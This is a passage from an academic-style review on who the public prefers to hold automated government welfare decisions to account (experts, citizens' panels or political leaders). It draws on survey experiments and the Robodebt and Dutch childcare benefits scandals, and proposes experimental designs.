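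### From Facebook to the welfare office

The panel and the jury in this experiment decided what happened to a post. Neither held anyone to account by questioning a decision that a contractor or algorithm had already made. Juror bias is a greater worry in that setting because a juror who hates a post can vote to remove it. A resident on an accountability panel who dislikes welfare claimants can only ask unhelpful questions, unless that panel also controls the consequences.

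The decisions also differ in that the claimant's subsidy has a correct amount, while people may never agree on what should happen to a hateful post. If participants valued experts for their competence, they should want them even more for the subsidy decision. The difference in subject therefore does not easily explain why experts came first in the American study and last in the Chinese one.

The study was also small and over-represented white and highly educated people. It predates ChatGPT, so opinions of the algorithm may have changed. Pan and colleagues excluded people who could not repeat details of the process and outcome they had just read about, but everyone rated all four processes, so this does less harm than the exclusions in China might have done.

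### Expertise as a reason to accept an agency's work

Another study also supports the case for experts. Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025), in *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, surveyed 1,476 people in the Netherlands in June 2022 about the European Food Safety Authority, an EU agency that assesses risks in food. Everyone read about its assessment of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. Half also read that the agency had relied on scientific experts, rigorous methods and data that met the highest standards. The researchers separately varied what people read about the agency's reputation for performance, legal procedure and moral conduct.

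Respondents rated whether the agency had made its assessment reasonably, whether they accepted its recommendation and whether they trusted it. The table gives the average of the three ratings on a 7-point scale.

| Reputation in the text | Without evidence of expertise | With evidence of expertise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 4.03 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| Good | 4.28 | 4.74 | 0.46 |
| Bad | 2.74 | 3.72 | 0.98 |

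Evidence of expertise raised the overall average from 3.69 to 4.40 (d = 0.47), an effect about three and a half times the size of the citizens' lead over experts in China. But Dutch respondents read what the experts had done, whereas the Chinese experiment mainly compared who the account holders were. An expert committee might have scored better in China if the text had explained what its members would check.

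Without evidence of expertise, a bad reputation lowered the agency's score by 1.29 points. Adding that evidence restored 0.98 points, but the agency still scored lower than when people read nothing about its record or expertise. A good reputation made no significant difference compared with no information. If people judge account holders in the same way, a committee would lose a lot of legitimacy by missing a scandal but gain little by advertising its past successes. Most respondents had been unfamiliar with the agency beforehand, and most residents would probably know as little about a new oversight committee.

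However, the European Food Safety Authority was the body being judged, so its position is more like the welfare office's than an overseer's. The equivalent would be a welfare office announcing that statisticians have tested its subsidy system. Residents might welcome the news and still want somebody outside the office to ask about the €150. Rimkutė and Mazepus also did not test a version in which lay people did the work, so their results cannot show whether a citizens' panel would have done better or worse.

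The public also views some kinds of experts very differently from others. In Finland, policy proposals tend to gain legitimacy when they come from university researchers, but not when they come from think tanks, many of which have visible political ties. Average support for experts can also hide divisions among the public. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?* (2026), based on surveys of more than 7,500 people in five countries, links populist attitudes to less willingness to accept expert advice. A city that gives oversight to experts may therefore reassure many residents, but not those who distrust its institutions most.

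### Whether citizens' panels should advise or decide

Most people will never sit on a citizens' panel, so its effect on public acceptance depends on what outsiders think of it. Goldberg (2021), in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, asked 167 students at the University of Stuttgart to judge panels that differed in their powers, membership and other features. The panels could have four degrees of authority:

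- officials and politicians rework the panel's recommendation
- the panel issues a recommendation that nobody reworks
- the recommendation goes to a referendum
- the panel's decision is binding

The weaker forms are common in Germany, but stronger ones exist elsewhere. Goldberg notes that Ireland held referendums on proposals about same-sex marriage and abortion from its citizens' assemblies, and that the Polish city of Gdańsk carries out recommendations that more than 80 per cent of a panel's members support.

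The students wanted panels to have limited authority and to represent the population as fully as possible. This matches Lafont's objection to binding panels. As in the Facebook study, substance mattered as well as procedure, since the students' judgements also depended on their own views and on how important they thought the issue was.

Goldberg's May 2019 study was exploratory, and its participants were not typical citizens. Before giving their views, they read arguments for and against the different designs, including Lafont's criticism. Goldberg wanted them to be better informed because few people know how such panels work. The reading achieved this, but it may also have made them warier of binding decisions.

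People can want a citizens' panel and still want its power to be limited. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, the political scientist Micha Germann found that involving a panel can make a decision-making process seem substantially more legitimate. He qualifies this result for panels whose membership is even slightly unrepresentative. Most panels are in practice, because they are small and many people decline the invitation.

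A small panel can easily leave out the people a decision affects most. Suppose one adult in ten claims a housing subsidy and a city draws panel members at random. A panel of 12 would have a 28 per cent chance of including no claimants, and a panel of 25 would have a 7 per cent chance. These chances would be higher if claimants accepted invitations less often than other people. The city could reserve seats for claimants, but the panel would then represent the population less exactly. The University of Stuttgart's *Citizen forums*, which presents a German survey project on such panels, recommends random selection over open invitations but advises organisers to match the number and choice of members to the topic and how much it affects them. On that advice, a panel on housing subsidies could reasonably include more claimants than a panel on street lighting.

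Panels of this kind usually discuss what a government should do next, so they do not hold it to account. If people want oversight panels to have limited authority too, they should prefer a residents' panel that publishes a judgement and lets the council decide the consequences.

What the council did with the judgement would then matter a great deal. Evidence from Belgium suggests that a government that rejects a panel's recommendations can have less public support than one that never set up a panel. Expert advice may carry a similar risk. Ingelbeen's *Legitimacy at Risk?* describes a vignette experiment in Flanders in which both citizens and experts judge the result when a government adopts, rejects or conceals expert recommendations on either a moral or a technical issue. The experiment does not compare experts with a citizens' panel, but concealment is a realistic danger for automated decisions,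 since a welfare office that commissions an audit of its system may prefer that nobody read it.

### Three different jobs

People may want experts to advise a government, or even decide for it, without wanting officials to answer only to experts. A claimant could be glad that statisticians designed the subsidy system and, for that reason, want someone else to question it. This would reconcile the American and Chinese results, because the expert panel at Facebook made decisions, while the experts in China held somebody to account.

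| Experiment | Job | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Deciding | Experts, users, contractors and algorithms | Experts above users |
| Rimkutė and Mazepus | Recommending | An agency with and without evidence of expertise | Expertise helps |
| Goldberg | Advising or deciding | Citizens' panels with different powers | Limited authority preferred |
| Wang and colleagues | Holding to account | Leaders, citizens and experts | Citizens above experts |

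Of these four, only Goldberg tested whether the job itself makes a difference, and only for citizens' panels that advise or decide. The other three kept the job the same, so they can only suggest that it matters.

In several European countries, people tend to prefer independent experts to elected politicians for designing and carrying out policies. On most issues they have no such preference about who makes the decision itself, though climate policy is an exception. This preference for experts is narrower than stealth democracy would lead us to expect. It also doesn't show who people think should hold decision-makers to account, because the experts who carry out a policy are the ones who have to explain it when it goes wrong.

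Any of three other differences between the American and Chinese studies might also have reversed the ranking. One study concerned a private company and the other a public body, the participants lived under different political systems, and the Americans judged disputes about other people's posts while the Chinese respondents imagined a decision about their own welfare.

A single experiment could separate the job from the rest. Everyone would read about the same subsidy system, and chance would determine whether experts or citizens were involved and whether they set the rules or questioned the office afterwards. Suppose experts led by 0.20 standard deviations when they set the rules, while citizens led by 0.13 when they held the office to account, as they did in China. The effect of the job on the experts' lead would be:

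0.20 − (−0.13) = 0.33 standard deviations

If each person read one version, an experiment with four groups of about 290 people would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The total, roughly 1,160 people, is fewer than Rimkutė and Mazepus surveyed.

The same experiment could include a mixed body. Pan and colleagues suggest adding an expert facilitator to a jury of users, or requiring jurors to have some credentials. None of the four experiments in the table offered people such a combination. Respondents in China who rated citizens above experts might have preferred a residents' panel with a statistician to either group alone.

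## Why respondents might rank citizens above experts

Wang and colleagues attribute experts' low ranking mainly to conditions in China, where people may associate experts with the government, hold populist views or have lost trust after Covid-19. Their article's main text reports no test of these explanations, or of several others that fit the ranking about as well. But each explanation has other implications, and researchers have tested some of these.

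### Experts as part of the state

Experts in China usually have some connection to the government. Wang and colleagues suggest that respondents therefore expect experts to share the government's interest in efficiency and pay less attention to ethical risks. In the subsidy case, such respondents would expect an expert committee to check how many files the welfare office clears in a day before checking who had lost €150 a month.

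Experts' closeness to the state may not be the main reason they scored below citizens. Political leaders are even closer to it and scored slightly higher than experts, although chance could explain that gap. The respondents also reported high trust in the government, so many of them may have seen the experts' connection to it as an advantage. *Public attitudes towards experts in China* (2024) supports this possibility with a survey in which people who trusted the political system more were also more likely to recognise the benefits that experts can offer.

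The explanation could still hold if leaders have an advantage that makes up for their position. Leaders can order back payments, whereas experts might seem to have the same loyalties without that power. If so, experts should rank higher when people see them as independent. Shao and Ieong (2024) describe the closest test, a survey experiment with more than 1,600 people in China, in *Expert opinion and public support of genetically modified food policy*. Endorsement by foreign experts raised support for the policy more than endorsement by Chinese experts, who have closer connections with the government. But the experts' professional affiliations made no significant difference, and foreign experts may also seem more prestigious.

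Shao and Ieong also found that experts who endorsed the policy raised support for it, while experts who opposed it had no effect. This matters for oversight because an account holder is most useful when it finds fault. If people ignore experts who object, a critical report on the subsidy system might change few minds. But the result may be specific to genetically modified food, especially if many people already had doubts about it.

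### Populism and the pandemic

Populists set ordinary people against an elite. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) separates political populism, which targets politicians, from science-related populism, which targets academics and their claim to know better than common sense. Someone who holds both views should rate citizens above both leaders and experts. This explanation fits the Chinese ranking better than closeness to the state does.

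In the survey behind *Public attitudes towards experts in China*, respondents generally agreed that the will of the people should come before expert opinion. *Who are the people*, an analysis of 61 cases of Chinese populism, links one form of populism to an emotional aversion to scientists and experts. Because every case was populist, the analysis describes this hostility but can't show how many people share it.

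Wang and colleagues also describe trust in experts in China as relatively low. If "experts" means scientists, the available data do not support this claim. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and combined answers to 12 questions about scientists into a score from 1 (very low trust) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country's score was low. Pearson (2026) reports in a *Nature* feature, *The surprising truth about trust in science*, that China ranked near the middle.

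China's exact position is less certain. Two countries' averages are comparable only if people with the same underlying trust give the same answers in both. The researchers' own tests did not establish this, and Ma (2026) objects that they compared the averages anyway. If Chinese respondents tend to avoid the top of a scale, China could rank below a country whose people trust scientists no more. The objection also applies to the survey's finding that people with science-related populist attitudes trust scientists less, because that finding relies on the same scores. It does less to weaken the conclusion that Chinese trust is not low. A country in the middle of the ranking scores roughly 0.6 points above the neutral answer, so only a strong habit of giving favourable answers could hide real distrust.

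A populist minority could have produced the citizens' whole lead over experts, even in a country where most people think well of scientists, because the lead was so small. If one-fifth of respondents rated citizens 0.9 points higher than experts and the rest had no preference, the average lead would be about 0.18 points.

General trust is a poor guide to whom people want as an overseer. Pearson cites a 2025 survey by the Edelman Trust Institute, a think tank, in which 76 per cent of people in 28 countries trusted scientists and 49 per cent trusted government leaders. If people chose the group they trusted more, experts should have beaten leaders easily in the Chinese experiment. Studies of government AI tend to measure support for its use, not views on who should oversee it. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed people in the UK and Japan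 and found that trust in government consistently predicted support, while trust in other people mattered less. This suggests that people would have more confidence in political leaders than in a residents' panel, but respondents did not have to choose between them.

The suggestion about Covid-19 holds only if trust in experts fell during or after the pandemic. Times Higher Education's *The coronavirus outbreak has exposed China’s distrust of experts* describes a dispute that might have lowered it. When two Chinese research institutes announced joint findings, other medical experts called them "false propaganda", and members of the public suspected vested interests. But the article, an opinion piece, traces the public's suspicion of experts to the internet and to incidents over the previous decade, so the distrust would predate the pandemic.

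The pandemic also made the state more popular for a time. Using a national survey repeated eight times, Guan, Guang and colleagues found that the Wuhan lockdown raised confidence in the central government and that the early success of the zero-Covid policy helped to sustain it. If people associate experts with the state, experts might have gained too. The sudden end of zero-Covid in late 2022 may have reversed these gains. Cologna and colleagues collected their data at roughly that time, between November 2022 and August 2023, but they have no earlier Chinese score for comparison.

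### Overseers who resemble the respondent

People may prefer citizens because they expect citizens to be like them. A claimant might think that a panel of residents would understand better than a committee of professors what happens when the rent is due and the subsidy is €150 short. If this explains the preference, citizens should lose their advantage when their background differs from the claimant's, and experts should gain support when they share that background.

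AI may strengthen this preference. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* reports survey experiments in the Norwegian Citizen Panel, a recurring survey. When officials used AI to support their decisions, respondents sometimes wanted officials more similar to themselves and tended to consider technical expertise less important. The researchers suggest that as AI takes over technical judgements, people care more about shared experience and empathy.

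Wang and colleagues expected the complexity of AI to increase the demand for experts. Their prediction may have failed partly because people think the machine already supplies the expertise. This reasoning works better for officials who use the system, and may be able to rely on its arithmetic, than for overseers, who have to find out whether that arithmetic is wrong.

Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in the United States to choose who should check welfare applications for eligibility and completeness. The choices were officials and AI systems with randomly varied characteristics. Black respondents preferred a Black official but had no clear preference between other officials and AI. This suggests that people do not automatically prefer a human reviewer to a machine, and that who the human is can matter more than whether the reviewer is human.

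But respondents of every race generally preferred a Black woman with five or six years of training, so resemblance cannot fully explain their choices. White respondents may have expected her to treat applicants more fairly, or may have wanted to give a socially acceptable answer. The preference also shows that people can value experience and background together. Pearson describes similar research by the political scientist James Druckman and colleagues, who found that people from groups sceptical of science place more trust in scientists who share their characteristics. Women, for instance, trusted female scientists more than male ones. A city that wanted an expert committee could therefore try to choose experts who resemble the claimants.

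### Fairness as a question of values

Respondents could think experts highly competent and still not want them as overseers. If they saw the welfare decision mainly as a question of fairness, they had little reason to put experts first, because expertise gives nobody special authority on such questions.

People distinguish competence from other qualities. Across the 68 countries, Cologna and colleagues found that scientists scored 4.02 for competence but only 3.33 for openness to other people's views. While 78 per cent of respondents considered scientists qualified for important research, 42 per cent thought they paid attention to what others think. In Gaozhao and Wright's American experiment, respondents considered AI more efficient than officials but less able to apply equity. A claimant might expect a statistician to find the fault in the system but doubt that the statistician would listen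 to her.

However, people do not seem to want scientists confined to technical matters. Only 21 per cent of respondents in the 68 countries disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy, which involves many questions of value.

The details of the Chinese experiment do not fit this explanation very well either. The software calculated a sum from existing records, and the text mentioned possible mistakes, so much of the overseer's work would have been technical. Respondents also ranked the account holders in the same order on acceptance, trust and fairness, but if values explained the ranking, we would expect citizens to have a larger lead on fairness. Experts had no relative advantage even when the AI system or its developer gave the account, which is when technical knowledge should be most useful. The experiment was too small to settle that last point, but its results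 do not suggest that respondents wanted experts to handle technical questions and citizens to handle moral ones.

### The respondent as the claimant

Wang and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that they would soon receive a subsidy, but that the office had not yet settled the amount. They then raised the question of how respondents' rights would be protected if there were mistakes. To someone in this position, "citizens" could easily mean "people like me who are waiting for their money". Political leaders and experts have no such stake, and leaders may want to save money.

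This explanation is easy to confuse with resemblance, but the two predict different preferences. A retired claimant shares a student claimant's interest in correct payments but little else. A young engineer who has never needed a subsidy may resemble the student but doesn't share that interest. The student should prefer the retired claimant if having allies on the panel matters to her, and the engineer if resemblance does.

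The citizens' lead should also shrink when the subsidy goes to someone else. A respondent who reads the same text as a taxpayer might worry that a panel of claimants would be too generous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that personal interest may have influenced their results, and they are unsure whether the pattern would hold for decisions that affect respondents less. Their experiment cannot compare the two situations because every participant read about a personal subsidy.

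But self-interest could also favour experts. A claimant who mostly cares about receiving the right €450 has good reason to want the overseer most likely to notice the outdated employment record, and that could be a statistician. Self-interest best explains the preference for citizens if respondents worried more about an unsympathetic overseer than an incompetent one.

### What people picture when they read "experts"

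The word "experts" covers university statisticians, welfare lawyers, civil servants and consultants to the company that built the system. Suppose half of respondents picture independent statisticians and give them an average trust score of 5.4, while the other half picture company consultants and give them 4.6. Experts would average 5.0 and rank below citizens, who score 5.2, even though independent statisticians might have ranked above citizens if everyone had pictured them.

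Cologna and colleagues gave respondents a definition of scientists because the word's meaning varies between languages. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* distinguishes between scientific occupations rather than assuming they are all the same. It examines how people's evaluations of each occupation affect their willingness to let that occupation influence how society's problems are handled.

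"Citizens" is a vague word too, so vagueness explains the ranking only if it lowers support for experts more than support for citizens. It may well do so, because people judge experts mainly by their professional experience, according to *Public attitudes towards experts in China*, and the word "experts" alone doesn't describe that experience. People don't need to know someone's career to accept them as a citizen. But Shao and Ieong found that experts' affiliations made little difference in China, so telling respondents where the experts work might not raise support for them much.

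After each text, Wang and colleagues asked respondents to identify the account giver and the account holder, and excluded people who failed this check. This would have removed respondents who confused the overseeing experts with the developers, but not someone who correctly remembered the word "experts" and pictured people employed by the developer.

### Caution under authoritarian rule

Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise political leaders in a survey, even one that promises anonymity. This caution would raise the leaders' scores and make the citizens' lead over them look too small. If it added 0.1 points to the leaders' average, the real lead would be about 0.22 points instead of 0.12. Leaders would also fall slightly below experts, as expected if people dislike closeness to the state. Caution could therefore hide evidence for the explanation Wang and colleagues favour.

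Self-censorship less easily explains why respondents ranked citizens above experts. Criticising unnamed experts is presumably less risky than criticising leaders, so respondents had less reason to hide their views of experts. They might still have thought that praising ordinary citizens was the safest answer in a state that claims to govern in the people's name.

*Power in the Loop*, a paper for a 2026 sociology conference, indicates that respondents do not suppress all criticism. It examines China's Health Code, which rated people's infection risk during the pandemic and could send them into quarantine. When people felt sure that the system had classified them wrongly, they were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable if human officials had taken part in it than if the system had decided alone. This held after the researchers accounted for trust in local and central government.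 Fear of criticising officials should have had the opposite effect.

The paper also shows that ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration, which can limit access to city services, were more likely than others to consider full automation the more legitimate option. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement. The researchers suggest that disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while Party members expected to benefit from officials' discretion. People in China may therefore judge an overseer partly by how they expect that overseer to treat their own group, which supports the explanations based on resemblance and self-interest.

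This seems to conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues that officials are the preferred account givers, but a person may want an official to answer for her quarantine status without wanting one to interfere with it. Criticising a minor official's decision is also less sensitive than giving political leaders a low score, so the Health Code study does not show that respondents rated leaders honestly.

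A list experiment could help to show whether respondents trust political leaders to protect their rights. Half of them would see three harmless statements, and the other half would see the same three plus "political leaders would protect my rights if the system made a mistake". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with. If the first group averaged 1.5 and the second 2.0, about half of the second group must agree with the added statement, but nobody would have revealed a personal opinion of leaders.

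### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Wang and colleagues measured each respondent's trust in government and offer their data on request, so it may already be possible to test one of the explanations. If respondents rate experts lower for being close to the state, the citizens' lead over experts should be largest among those who trust the government least. Such a pattern would be only suggestive, because people who distrust the government also differ from others in education, income and much else.

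A new experiment could use the same welfare decision but change the features that the explanations disagree about.

| Explanation | What researchers would vary or measure | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the state | Whether the experts work for a ministry or an independent university | University experts score higher |
| Populism | Populist attitudes, measured before the vignette | Citizens lead mainly among populists |
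| Resemblance | Whether the overseers share the respondent's age and background | Overseers who do score higher |
| Values | Whether the dispute is about a wrong record or an acceptable rate of underpayment | Citizens lead by more on the rate |
| Personal stake | Whether the subsidy is the respondent's or a stranger's | Citizens lead by less for a stranger |
| Vague wording | Whether the text describes the experts' training and experience | Described experts score higher |
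| Caution | Whether respondents rate leaders openly or through a list | Leaders do worse in the list |

Some of these changes would affect more than one explanation. Saying that experts work for a university makes them seem more independent, but it also makes the description more specific. Researchers should therefore describe ministry and university experts as having identical training, and keep a version that says only "experts". For the same reason, the experiment should include claimants who do not resemble the respondent and non-claimants who do.

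The experiment would have to be large, because the citizens' lead over experts was only about 0.13 standard deviations. To show that this lead disappears when the subsidy is a stranger's, researchers would have to compare four versions of the scenario, pairing citizens and experts with each kind of subsidy. If each person read one version, the experiment would need about 1,750 people per version, or 7,000 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could test several other features on the same people, as long as each feature varied independently. Including political leaders would take another 3,500 people. Testing an explanation that accounted for only half of the lead would take four times as many people.

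Repeating the experiment in a democracy would help to test the explanations specific to China. If Dutch respondents, for example, ranked citizens above experts by a similar margin, the main reason there could not be experts' close ties to a one-party state or fear of criticising its leaders. If they ranked experts first, researchers could check which of the features varied in the experiment influenced respondents more in one country than in the other.

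## How the three kinds of account holder perform in practice

Experiments can show whom people would trust to question a welfare office, but not whether that person would find the mistake in its calculations. Two well-documented failures, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, provide some evidence. In both, governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people for years, while politicians, specialists and claimants all had chances to intervene. For each case, it helps to ask who obtained the information, who understood it, who judged the government, and what followed.

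### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Robodebt recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later established how it worked (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The system compared the income people had declared to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment the employer had given, often the whole year. But the law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight.

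Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The system spreads this over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$500 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. A 10 per cent penalty brings the debt to A$2,860.

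The fault resembles the one in the subsidy calculator. Nobody needed to understand machine learning to find it, because it lay in the kind of if-then rule that Engstrom says a person could print out and follow. But the scale was new. Officials had previously chosen about 20,000 files a year for manual review, whereas the government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible.

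In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop the idea and work on the necessary changes to the law. By 3 March officials no longer mentioned averaging in their proposal for cabinet and stated that no new legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved the proposal. Several outsiders then examined the scheme.

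| Date | Who examined it | Conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Australian Council of Social Service | Averaging produces wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | The system calculates debts accurately from the available information | Ministers cited the report against critics |
| From 2017 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | An average alone cannot prove a debt | The department corrected individual cases and continued |
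| After April 2017 | A Senate committee | Adverse findings | Ministers cited the Ombudsman's report |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm advising the government | The law does not permit averaging | Officials left the advice in draft |
| November 2019 | Federal Court | Averaged income cannot establish a debt | The government stopped, and later repaid people |

The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, explained the fault in a letter to the minister for human services about three months after the full online launch. The letter also objected to the penalty and to debt collection that began without warning.

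The Ombudsman seemed better placed to investigate because it was independent of the department and could ask for its documents. The office obtained the 2014 legal advice, but senior officials falsely claimed that the department had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* concluded that one of these officials, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office for leaving the question of legality out of its report. In a passage that The Canberra Times quotes, the commission found that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism. Bovens classifies an ombudsman as an administrative account holder, but an expert committee that depended on the department for its facts could fail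 in the same way.

The tribunal got the law right but had little effect beyond the cases in front of it. Its first-level decisions were not public. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal would have changed that, but the department did not appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read an important 2017 decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). An appeals system can therefore help each person who uses it while the agency repeats the same mistake with everyone else.

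Ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time. According to The New Daily (2023), the Royal Commission found that the scheme would probably have ended if one minister, Christian Porter, had promptly asked for advice on its legal basis in early 2017. This was worse than forum drift, where account holders are merely inattentive, because ministers had approved the policy and promised savings from it.

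Two recipients finally took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department reduced the debt to nil, hoping to end the proceedings before the court could rule. The second case produced the declaration that averaging could not establish a debt. The delay mattered because most of the reviews came after the warnings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four in five took place after ACOSS had written to the minister.

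### What followed for claimants and officials

In 2020 the government agreed to write off A$1.751 billion in debts and refund the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid, an average of roughly A$1,960 each. A class action added A$112 million in 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The Royal Commission began after a change of government in 2022, so the politicians who received its report had not run the scheme. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. SBS reports that the 2021 settlement had not taken this new evidence into account. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Some individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

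Individual officials and politicians faced fewer consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. ACOSS (2026) called the findings devastating for the people Robodebt had harmed. The courts had secured money for claimants, but the main consequence for an official who had misled the Ombudsman nine years earlier was a public finding of corruption.

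### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) traces the affair to an algorithm for finding fraudulent claims. But even if the algorithm wrongly flagged parents, that does not explain why officials demanded full repayment over a small mistake, so an account holder who tested only its error rate would have missed much of the harm.

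Parents could tell that the accusations were false, but journalists made the public notice. DutchNews.nl (2024) credits reporting by the broadcaster RTL in 2018 with bringing the scandal to light, while a headline in NL Times credits an MP, Renske Leijten. Parliament then investigated. *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reports that its committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament itself and judges had all played a part in the scandal. Dutch judges had helped to leave parents powerless against an unlawful practice, whereas a court in Australia ended the one there.

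The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, a much more visible political consequence than any in Australia. But an election was already due two months later, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister. The resignation also did little to get parents their money.

Outside advisers initially underestimated the scale of the problem. A committee under Piet Hein Donner first recommended compensation for about 300 families. In March 2020 it proposed including more parents, but Donner still thought that only the worst affected could receive compensation (DutchNews.nl, 2020). By February 2026 about 69,000 people had applied and the government had recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000 (Rijksoverheid, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, 2026). The figures are not directly comparable, because the criteria became broader. Even so, an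 expert committee can competently answer the question it is given and still miss most of the people affected.

Deciding how much each parent had lost took a different kind of judgement. About 9,000 parents were waiting in March 2026 for a committee that assesses actual losses. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that the government expected the committee to need another 15 years. That implies only about 600 cases a year. The government therefore asked these parents to choose quicker routes that mostly pay standard amounts. A foundation set up by Princess Laurentien runs one of them. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation was handling about 300 applications a month and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the government's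 target for the end of 2027.

Generosity towards claimants also carried a risk of error. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) attributes its estimate to unnamed sources. If the estimate is right, nearly half of the recognised victims were wrongly compensated. The ministry said officials had assumed the records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had not received one. The government, which had earlier disbelieved parents on weak evidence, may therefore have accepted many of their claims on evidence that was also weak. A claimants' panel would also need somebody to verify its members' accounts.

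### Why scandals give a distorted picture

These cases became famous because oversight failed for years, so they cannot show how often it fails. When an account holder finds a fault in the first month, the office corrects it and few people hear about it.

Suppose experts oversee 900 faulty systems and catch the fault early in 90 per cent of them, while ministers oversee 100 and catch it in 60 per cent. The experts are better at the job, yet 90 scandals will occur under their oversight and only 40 under the ministers'. Someone who studied only the scandals might conclude that ministers were the safer choice.

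The cases help explain how oversight fails, especially in Australia, where the Royal Commission could compare what officials knew with what they told outsiders. They are less useful for comparing the three kinds of account holder, because nobody can know whether a residents' panel would have done better than the Ombudsman in 2017. A fairer test would give groups of councillors, benefit recipients and statisticians the same file containing a planted error, and count how many groups of each kind found it.

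### What citizens know and how many take part

ACOSS did better than the Ombudsman in 2016 and 2017, but it is a national organisation, not a dozen residents chosen by lot. Most people do not seek out opportunities to discuss government AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three governments' requests for public comment on AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, or roughly one for every 50,000 Australians, one million Americans and 700,000 Colombians.

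The people who responded were not typical citizens either. Academics sent more than half of the Colombian responses. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American ones, but Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders rather than the broad public.

The governments made it hard to take part, so low participation does not prove that people have nothing to contribute. The American request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments and published its final plan six days later, with much the same structure and content as the draft. Australia tried harder. It held a series of roundtables and an online meeting for 345 people, and explained how it had used some of the suggestions. Even so, Aaronson and Moreno do not consider any of the three governments truly responsive.

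These requests also concerned policy in general, and the American one dealt with AI models whose developers publish their inner workings. A claimant who has just lost €150 a month has a more pressing reason to speak. In Bovens's terms, the consultations were participation rather than accountability, so they are weak evidence of how many claimants would accept an invitation to question the welfare office.

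Lack of knowledge is also a problem in local government. A study by the Netherlands Institute for Social Research found that 64 per cent of people were satisfied with their local government, compared with 34 per cent for national politics. Yet few knew who ran their municipality or which parties governed it, according to NL Times' *Many people in the Netherlands uninformed about local government, risking accountability* (2026). Local newspapers also have fewer resources to scrutinise councils. The researchers questioned whether residents with so little information could hold local authorities to account. People can evidently be satisfied with a public body they know too little to check, and the same could be true of an oversight panel.

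But claimants have useful knowledge even if they know nothing about government. One Robodebt recipient told a Senate inquiry that officials kept insisting the person's circumstances had changed when they had not, according to testimony reproduced in *Robodebt*, a legal blog (barnoldlaw, 2022). Recipients had little chance of working out the averaging method, because their debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount, but they could still recognise a wrong answer. A statistician could use several hundred similar complaints to decide where to start looking.

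### What officials do when they expect questions

How well an account holder performs also depends on how officials see it. *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability in the public sector* (Overman, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) presents a measure of whether public employees consider an account holder legitimate and expert, tested on two samples in the Netherlands. The two perceptions can differ. The official who confirmed the €300 might accept that residents have a right to question her but doubt that they would understand her answer. She might also respect a statistician's skill but wonder whether the statistician had the authority to question her.

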